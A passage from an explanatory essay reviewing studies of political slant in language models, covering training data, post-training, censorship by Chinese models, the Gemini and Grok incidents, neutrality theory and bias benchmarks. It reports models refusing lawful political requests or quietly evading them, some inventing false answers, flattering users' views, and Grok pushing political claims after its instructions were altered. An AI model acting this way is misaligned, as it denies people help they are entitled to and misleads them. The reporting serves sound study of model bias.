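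| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

As a check that didn't depend on language models, the team counted news articles by the known leaning of their outlets. Left-leaning outlets had more articles than right-leaning ones in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

The post-training sets contain less political content than the pretraining sets, but that content is much more lopsided. Developers have the most control over post-training data, so this complicates the idea that they passively inherit slant from the web.

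The overall ratios don't show the balance on any one subject. Much of the right-leaning text was about taxation, markets and gun laws, while the left-leaning text had more about affordable housing, renewable energy and minority rights. A dataset with twice as much left-leaning as right-leaning text could still be evenly balanced on tax cuts.

### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the opinions in the data with the models' own, on eight issues that include welfare, migration, environmental protection and free-market economics. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the data's score on that issue is:

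(S − O) / (S + O)

Thirty documents in favour and ten against give a score of 0.5. The team scored the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. Each model responded to each statement 2,160 times, across 72 different wordings.

The models mostly favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed free-market economics and strict limits on migration. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the average correlation between the model's scores and the data's scores was 0.88. When the data leaned heavily to one side on an issue, the model usually did too. Most of the models had hardly any lean on law and order, and neither did most of the datasets.

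A correlation this high doesn't show whether training preserves, weakens or exaggerates the data's slant. It would be 1 even if a model's scores were all exactly half as strong as the data's, or all twice as strong. Each correlation is also calculated from only eight points. For Falcon2 the plausible range runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it includes zero.

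The bigger problem is that the pretraining sets are so similar. Their scores on the eight issues have an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon2 would probably match Olmo 3's data almost as well as its own. The results therefore can't show that a model's opinions came from the particular text it was trained on. Ceron and colleagues say they found an association, and that changing the data might not change the model in proportion.

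The researchers think pretraining establishes the match, because Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished one. But base models answer such questions erratically, and Olmo 3 was the only family with data for every stage. The study also does not separate the two causes, because Olmo 3's web text and post-training examples lean the same way. On five of the eight issues, the post-training examples took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text. Separating the causes would require training otherwise identical models on text with a different political mix.

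### Chinese state media in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by Waight, Yang and colleagues, comes closer to that experiment. Five of its six studies are about China, where the government sends newspapers scripted articles to print. Researchers can recognise the scripts' wording wherever it appears.

The team first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with scripted articles or with news from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

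Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of commercial models in this way, so the researchers gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases distinctive of state media. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, so they had evidently seen this material in training.

In the third study, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, using Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web text. All three versions then went through ordinary post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original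 model's almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the largest.

After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy when asked in Chinese whether it is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on general web text both answered that it is an autocracy.

This experiment is the best evidence that pretraining text can cause slant, because the researchers changed the text and saw the answers change. It also shows that ordinary post-training doesn't necessarily remove the effect. But training a small model with little ability in Chinese on a concentrated set of Chinese news articles is a much stronger intervention than scattering the same articles through trillions of tokens.

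The remaining studies look for signs of the same effect in commercial models. A model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so state media should make its Chinese answers friendlier to the government than its English ones. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a question in Chinese and one to a question in English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% on other questions. With a language model as the judge, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern in answers to real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party.

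The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. Where the press is less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the local one.

Language comparisons are weaker evidence than the training experiment. People who write in Chinese might be kinder to China's government for reasons other than state scripts, and a developer's post-training might work less well in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state media best explains all six together. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional. The models in the paper are now old, although the team has replicated three of the studies with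 newer models.

### State media in languages with little text

State media should matter most in languages with little other text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a large open collection of web text. About half are repeats from different crawls. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the collection, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. It supplied only 0.2% of the pages in Chinese, which has far more text of other kinds.

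"State media" here includes independent public broadcasters like the BBC, and such broadcasters account for all of the state media in Māori and Scottish Gaelic. Of the Uyghur state media pages, 58.5% came from outlets classed as state-controlled, which supplied about a tenth of all Uyghur text in the collection. That label doesn't necessarily mean Chinese propaganda, because since 2025 it has also covered American government broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia.

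State media makes up well under 1% of English pages, but state-controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent publishers blocking the crawlers that gather training data, possibly for good commercial reasons. State-controlled outlets, which usually want as many readers as possible, mostly didn't block them.

### Gemini's pictures and Grok's instructions

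Developers can also introduce a slant that the web doesn't contain while trying to correct an imbalance. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive ones. Gemini had drawn a pope as a woman, which a model wouldn't learn from the paintings and photographs of popes on the web. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

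In May 2025, xAI's Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI acknowledged that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, steering it towards a political topic. Two months later, Grok published posts praising Hitler, which xAI also blamed on instructions. Training data can't change overnight, so a sudden shift after a new instruction is about the clearest evidence outsiders can get that the instruction caused it.

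People noticed these cases quickly because they were extreme. A developer could make a chatbot's answers slightly more favourable to one party's tax policy without any single answer being striking enough to post online.

Smaller differences between companies' models also suggest that political slant comes from developers, because the companies pretrain on broadly similar web text. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left by similar amounts. Only Grok's average score was conservative, but its scores varied so much that the lean could be due to chance.

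### Refusals by Chinese models

China's rules on generative AI give developers there a legal reason to control political answers. Companies must pass a security assessment. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, mostly 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No non-Chinese model refused more than 3% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

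Training data alone probably doesn't explain these results. If censorship worked only by removing material from the Chinese web, the same model should do much better in English. Every model did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology can't explain it. Models that lack a fact also usually guess, but these declined to answer.

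ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the rules took effect in August 2023. That timing fits with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less, and Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove a causal link.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests when the cities and government were Chinese, and 24% when they were foreign. This difference rules out the possibility that the models are simply cautious about politics. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused to help with the same petition and suggested official channels.

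The models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support for it. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, with censors often tolerating criticism but removing posts that could bring crowds together. The models' refusals look more like the result of a rule than of one-sided text, though Liu and colleagues can't separate the two.

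Counting refusals can understate how often models avoid political requests. In Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English.

### How American models treat repressive governments

Meta's independent Oversight Board found a milder pattern in ten models from five American companies and China's DeepSeek. For its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), researchers in Australia asked the models for material criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about five freer countries.

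In the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested protest flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles, but none about Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro refused most of the Thai requests, usually citing criminal law or the offence of insulting the monarch in its reasoning.

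Anthropic and Google have no obvious reason to protect the Thai king. A likelier explanation is that the models learned about the law from their training data and learned in post-training to be careful about anything illegal. Suzor stresses that the study doesn't establish the reason, according to the Digital Constitutionalism Network's *DCN Member Nicolas Suzor on How AI May Be Globalising Restrictions*.

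Developers can avoid this result, whatever its cause. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on well-founded claims critical of China, and ten treated them much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with these claims (83%) than with harmless political claims (70%), so its refusals reflected general caution about politics.

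### Base models compared with finished ones

Comparing a model before and after post-training should show which stage adds the slant. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) made this comparison for seven small open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the two sides disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and also asked which acted *less* justifiably, so that a model couldn't appear biased merely by preferring the first option.

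Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China. After post-training, all three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese ones had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from roughly even odds in the base model to about 18 to 1 in China's favour in the finished version. An instruction to answer neutrally reduced this preference but didn't remove it.

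Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Qwen is a strong example, because its base model answered the multiple-choice questions readily and showed no preference. The evidence for the general claim is weaker. Six of the seven models shifted towards their maker's home country or region, but a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The researchers also acknowledge that post-training might reveal a preference that the base model already had but that multiple-choice questions didn't detect.

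Their own figures provide some evidence that pretraining influences slant. All seven base models became more favourable to China when the questions were in Chinese, as Waight and colleagues' account predicts. Most of the shifts were small, and the wording may have contributed to them, since the Chinese scenarios imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency.

The two studies also test different things. Waight and colleagues asked about leaders and party institutions, and state media wording is far more common in Chinese text about those subjects than in Chinese text generally. Bladon and Bent used invented incidents and left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. A base model could easily have learned the official view of Xi without favoring China in an invented dispute over airspace.

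On domestic politics, *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies, mostly about the United States, found that finished models were further left than their base models. The change isn't uniform, as *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training reversed the direction of Llama models' bias on some questions, including one about state security.

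*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) shows why a base model may not have one political position. Tam had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". It wrote in whichever voice the opening words suggested. The finished model answered the same prompts with neutral descriptions and lists of arguments.

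These studies suggest that pretraining enables a model to write from many political viewpoints, some much more fluently than others, and that post-training largely determines which one users see. Developers therefore bear most of the responsibility for a chatbot's usual tone and for what it refuses. The pretraining text probably matters more for what the model states as fact about a government or policy, especially in a language with few competing sources. Nobody has yet worked out how much each stage contributes to the ordinary leftward lean on policy questions.

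### What filtering the data can change

Developers can leave out parts of the web they distrust, as the Latvian company Tilde did for a model that covers 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team first blocked websites known for Russian propaganda. The team still found anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining data, so it sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

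The report on the model gives scores for grammar, comprehension and knowledge, but these scores don't show whether the filtering reduced slant. Removing whole topics also removes what Russian dissidents and independent historians wrote about them. The model then has to rely on text in other languages for those subjects, which may be an improvement but doesn't by itself make the model balanced.

Blocking websites is more precise but misses a great deal. Only 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other sites, which a list of banned outlets wouldn't include.

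Ordinary quality filters don't seem to reduce the slant much either. Ceron and colleagues examined four pretraining sets whose developers had filtered them quite differently, and all four leaned the same way on the eight issues. A developer could add right-leaning text to even out the totals, but would first have to decide what proportions to aim for. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend an equal split, since giving every opinion equal space could mean including Nazism.

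Filtering also can't restore censored material. If censors have removed accounts of a protest from the Chinese web, a more carefully filtered set of Chinese pages still won't contain them.

### What post-training can and can't undo

Post-training is cheaper than rebuilding the data, and Tam's examples show that it can turn one-sided text into balanced answers. But it left much of the model's underlying structure in place. Using tweets by members of Congress, Tam found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that separates Republican from Democratic language. The pattern was still there after post-training, although the model's scores on it varied only about a quarter as much from prompt to prompt as before. In earlier experiments, strengthening the pattern made the post-trained model write more partisan text.

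Tam calls this shallow alignment and warns that a user who reveals a party allegiance might bring the partisanship back. The concern is reasonable, though the evidence comes from one small model last updated in 2024. Erasing the pattern wouldn't obviously be better, because a model that couldn't tell a Republican argument from a Democratic one could hardly give a fair account of both.

Post-training can also shift a model's politics by accident. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one version of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer Southern teams. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The political answers of both versions changed substantially, but usually in similar ways, with no clear liberal or conservative lean.

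Even training for accuracy may have political effects. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which training larger models to be truthful strengthened their left-leaning tendencies. The truthfulness examples may themselves have been slanted, or the evidence may favour the left-leaning answer on some of the questions. A developer who assumed the first explanation and retrained the model towards the centre could make it less accurate.

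Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) explains, so human ratings can also teach a model to agree with whoever is asking. Such a chatbot might praise a tax cut to its supporters and criticise it to its opponents, and a test that averaged its answers could find no slant.

Post-training can teach a model to present both sides, but it can't easily supply evidence that was missing from pretraining. If both news reports on Malawi's tax cut had come from a government news agency, a well-trained chatbot could warn the user, but it would need to search for an independent account, and the search might return the same agency's reports. When Li and colleagues gave four older models state media articles to consult on territorial disputes, the answers agreed less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and more in only 2.

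## Whether a neutral answer can be defined and measured

To remove a slant from a chatbot, a developer needs some idea of what a neutral answer would look like. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no chatbot can be fully neutral, but that some answers come closer than others and developers should try to get closer.

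### The case against perfect neutrality

They argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point. A moderate view on taxes is still a political position, and people to its left and right disagree with it. Silence isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever side is already stronger. If every chatbot declined to discuss a planned tax cut, a government with a safe majority could still pass it. The ideal of neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. And nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral, since its political effects are uncertain and outsiders can't see what the chatbot's makers intended.

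These arguments rule out less than they seem to. A chatbot can describe the left-wing, right-wing and moderate views on a tax without adopting any of them. The argument about silence is mainly an objection to refusing to answer. Fisher and colleagues themselves mention a possible reply to the argument about values: a principle may still be neutral in the sense that its justification doesn't depend on one way of life being better than another, as long as people accept that it depends on tolerance.

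The philosopher John Rawls distinguished between neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he argued that nobody could achieve all three together, and considered neutral effects "undoubtedly impossible". A chatbot can follow a neutral procedure with a neutral aim and still have an effect that isn't neutral. If it correctly reports that a tax cut cost twice what the government promised, the government may lose votes, even if the developer had no wish to hurt it and the chatbot would have reported the same about the opposition. Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher and colleagues build on this idea.

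A more radical objection is that even a plain description reflects a point of view. In NEPC's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?*, the teacher and blogger Peter Greene wonders whether a chatbot shows bias if it writes "Civil War" instead of "War Between the States". He thinks the search for unbiased answers assumes that every topic has an absolute truth. In his view, that assumption may hold for some physical objects but not for history, where people still argue about what caused that war.

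Greene is right that every description involves choices. A writer can call the same law a tax cut, tax relief or a tax giveaway, and has to leave out nearly everything about it. But that doesn't mean every description favours a side. Supporters and opponents could both use the sentence "The law cut the top rate from 40% to 37%." One practical way to check an answer is to ask people on each side what is missing or unfairly worded. This works well for a short factual answer but badly for the causes of a war, because historians disagree about which causes belong in the answer.

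### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight partial substitutes for neutrality. Four apply to a single answer: a chatbot can refuse, give related information without answering, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as biased. For example, a chatbot asked what share of a budget should go to schools could avoid the question by stating the ages of the children they teach. If it gave the current share, some readers might think it was endorsing that share.

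Three more apply to a chatbot as a whole. It can treat all users and comparable topics alike, or it can reflect each user's own politics. Its developer can also publish its known biases, perhaps on a "political nutrition label" like the labels on food. The eighth applies to the whole market, where many chatbots with different leanings could balance one another.

Each method has drawbacks. Refusing is safe and clear, but it frustrates users and could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. A list of views is informative but long, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Labeling bias may not protect users, since Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced political decisions even when users knew about the bias. Some of the methods also conflict, because a chatbot can't treat everyone alike and also reflect each user's politics.

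The researchers decided what treatment each type of question deserved, then checked which methods some models of the time used. They wanted several views on ordinary political questions, and GPT-4o gave them 99.3% of the time. They wanted a direct answer on statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7% of the time. Whether those responses were too neutral depends on whether one considers human rights a settled matter, and the researchers had to decide that before they could score the models. GPT-4o, which scored best overall, also classified the answers, including its own.

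### One question of evidence and one of values

Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and another asks for one arguing that the sun did. The first essay can draw on a lot of evidence, including the steep rise in carbon dioxide. The upper atmosphere has also cooled while the surface warmed, a pattern that greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun wouldn't. Decades of satellite measurements contradict the second essay's claim, because they show no increase in the sun's output large enough to explain the warming. An honest version of that essay could explain how the sun affected earlier climates, but it would have less evidence and more caveats than the first.

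To make the two essays equally convincing, the chatbot would have to invent evidence for one or withhold it from the other. Treating a less credible view as equally valid is false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism." The chatbot can still treat the two users alike by writing both essays willingly, applying the same standard of evidence and respecting both people, even though the essay with stronger evidence will be more convincing.

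Developers can easily write a target that misses this distinction. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits the company has used in training, including answering so that people could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". But if most supporters of one party accept a scientific finding and most of the other party's supporters reject it, a chatbot that reports it will sound partisan to many people. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, and in such cases accuracy should take priority.

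Suppose everyone accepts a forecast that a tax cut will give a typical household $300 a year and a very rich one $30,000, with no effect on public services. One person thinks the cut is good because everybody gains. Another thinks it is bad because the wider gap will give the rich more political power. A third thinks people are entitled to what they earn, whatever the effects. The second person's prediction about power is partly factual, but even if all three agreed on it, they could still disagree about how much it matters.

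Here a chatbot can give the three positions equal care without losing accuracy. It still has choices to make, such as whether to include a fourth position. Even the word "gain" isn't quite neutral, since the third person would say the household is *keeping* its own money.

### Several chatbots instead of one neutral one

Pluralists would rather have many openly partial sources than one neutral source. Newspapers are the usual model, since readers can compare a conservative paper with a liberal one. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall of Stanford writes that chatbots with different politics could compete to offer different, informed views or could become a media system controlled by billionaires.

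Fisher and colleagues point out that this balance doesn't exist yet, because most models lean the same way and companies rarely disclose their models' leanings. People also tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, so a supporter of the tax cut could pick a chatbot that supports it and never see the case against it. A single chatbot that presents several perspectives side by side avoids that problem, but its developer again has to choose the perspectives. Neither kind of pluralism helps with the question about the sun. Adding a chatbot that blames the sun, for example, would increase variety but leave its users worse informed.

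### Questionnaires and parliamentary votes

Researchers have often used political questionnaires to measure slant. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It turns the answers into a position on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. Both run from −10 to 10. Earlier studies mostly placed chatbots on the libertarian left.

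*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examined how far such results depend on the way researchers give the test. The study tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, using 300 set-ups that varied the instructions, the answer format, the order of the options and other details. On average, most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the results significantly. The results also shifted when the models had to reason in ordinary text before choosing an option, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

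The team worked out the test's secret scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. One proposition, about whether a free market requires limits on predatory multinationals, doesn't affect the score. Random answers average out to the exact centre, so a small model that hardly understands the propositions can look like a moderate. But the economic score of a single random set has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so roughly one set in three would fall more than 2 points to the left or right of centre.

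Parliamentary votes provide a much larger set of questions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and asked models to vote for or against each motion. They used experts' ratings of the parties to convert each model's votes into a political position. Models voted most like centre-left and centrist parties and least like right-wing conservative ones.

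This method doesn't rely on a few dozen hand-picked statements. But the models tested were small or old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and in the Netherlands their economic positions were between about 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is close to the center. Both methods also force the chatbot to choose. A chatbot that votes for a tax rise when it has only two options might still explain both sides well if a user asked about it normally.

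### Mirrored requests

Mirrored requests are closer to how people ordinarily use chatbots. Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly in American politics. Each pair covers opposite sides of the same issue, such as an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one in favour of Republican healthcare policy. Other pairs are for stories, jokes, opinions or an analysis of the evidence. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

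In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the top four roughly equal. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the Claude models had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

In the same test, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies, more than any other model, and refused 5% of requests. Llama 4 refused 9%.

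Two essays can get a high score if they are equally poor or equally misleading. An accurate model could lose points on the pair about the sun, since the grader looks for similar strength of evidence. Anthropic tested only the first reply to a short request, so the test would miss a slant that appears later in a conversation.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers a different risk, that the user's tone will sway the chatbot. The company wrote about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. On the American border, the neutral version asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The strongly liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the strongly conservative one describes an invasion. A model then grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying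 it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions had the largest effect. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Greene objects that adding bias to a question turns it into a different question, so the answers should differ. The test doesn't require identical answers, however. The grader checks each answer for particular faults, and correcting a user's facts doesn't count as dismissing their view.

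OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most questions aren't about politics. If one response in 200 concerned politics, the rate among political responses could be almost 2%. The company left out web search, so the test can't detect a slant in the choice of sources.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) applied the mirror method to international conflicts, as Bladon and Bent did with their airspace dispute. In each invented scenario, one country violates international law against another, and then the countries swap roles. Seven open models had to classify the act, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries. A judge model scored the differences between the two replies from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: loaded wording, seriousness of the harm, depth of argument, legal standards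 applied, and assignment of blame.

Any two long replies will differ somewhat, so the researchers also used invented countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, as controls. Across 5,600 pairs of prompts, every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. Out of a possible 15 points, the gap ranged from 0.50 for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The highest total score for any model was 4.96.

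Some models refused the task or rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. That is unequal treatment by the test's definition, but a model may have better reason to doubt one scenario than the other. If a user reports that Ukraine has invaded Russia without provocation, for example, the model's knowledge of the real war is relevant. The researchers reduced this problem by setting the scenarios in the future, and they also report scores that exclude these refusals and rejections.

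### What readers perceive as slanted

Another approach is to ask the public. Stanford's business school describes a study in which Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models. More than 10,000 Americans then rated the answers. For 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the models' slant. They perceived Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

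Raters can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, so this method can't distinguish a slanted answer from an accurate one that pleases one party. But such mistakes don't easily explain why Democrats also saw a lean towards their own side. The ratings also fit Anthropic's finding that Gemini was more even-handed than GPT-5, although the public rated earlier models. A developer that aimed only for good ratings would risk teaching its chatbot to avoid facts that annoy people.

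### How neutral answers shift with language

Most of these tests are in English. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers asked the model for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. Software converted each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, learned to separate the arguments for from the arguments against, and placed the neutral passages on the line between them. The average location of the neutral passages on that line is the combination's "neutral point".

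This design avoids an outside definition of the centre, because the model itself wrote both ends of the line. The researchers found that the neutral point moved when the language changed. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, and all the models showed similar patterns. No language leaned consistently one way. Two languages could differ widely on democracy but hardly at all, or in the opposite direction, on another topic. The shared pattern is a problem for pluralists, because someone who switches from one company's model to another's will often see much the same shift between languages.

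Systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between the ten neutral passages within each combination. Their prompts differed in phrasing, genre and the aspect of the topic they asked about, so rewording a request could change the answer more than switching languages. The researchers used only one set of translations, and its word choices may have caused part of the language effect. The software's scores matched human ratings only moderately for individual passages, but more closely when averaged by topic.

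Amayuelas and colleagues then graded matched pairs of passages in a test like Anthropic's. They judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven, with the worst results on gender, immigration and climate change. In the uneven pairs, the passage in favour was better about 11 times as often as the passage against. On climate change, the prompts asked models to support or oppose environmental policies, not to dispute the science. People who accept the evidence for human-caused warming still disagree about what to do, so that evidence alone doesn't justify the gap.

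### Training for even-handedness

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could learn even-handedness from slanted examples. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on articles written from strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative viewpoints. In one version, each article had a label describing its viewpoint. At test time, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, "UNBIASED".

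On Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, the model trained with labels was even-handed 64.8% of the time. A model trained on the same articles without labels scored 49.8%, and one with shuffled labels scored 49.4%, so the model had evidently learned what the labels meant. But the original model scored 82.0% when the researchers told it to be unbiased, so the labels made up just under half of the drop caused by training on slanted articles. The method may help developers who can't avoid slanted data, but it doesn't make an ordinary chatbot more balanced.

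Even these gains may be partly an artefact of the grading. One Claude model wrote the training articles and another graded the results, so the grader may have given higher scores to a familiar style.

### Models as judges and the audit of Grokipedia

Nearly all of these tests use one model to grade another, because people would take far too long to read thousands of answers. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. That shows the models are consistent, but two models can make the same mistakes. The average also doesn't show where the graders disagreed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one reply only sounded helpful and didn't do what the user had asked, particularly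 with Llama 4.

Judges can also have their own slant. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. Both rates are so low that a model's label for any one article is weak evidence of the article's slant.

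The choice of judge can change a result considerably. Three judges graded the same pairs for Amayuelas and colleagues, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, but the judges agreed on which topics were worst.

An audit of Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, shows the same pattern. xAI presented Grokipedia as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia when it launched in October 2025. The audit, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four models, including Grok, rated each article on a scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor".

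The table gives the share of articles that each judge considered neutral.

| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% |

The four judges' standards differ widely, with Claude rating few articles as neutral and DeepSeek nearly all of them. Yet all four rated Wikipedia as the more neutral of the two, including Grok, and there is no obvious reason it would be biased against its own work.

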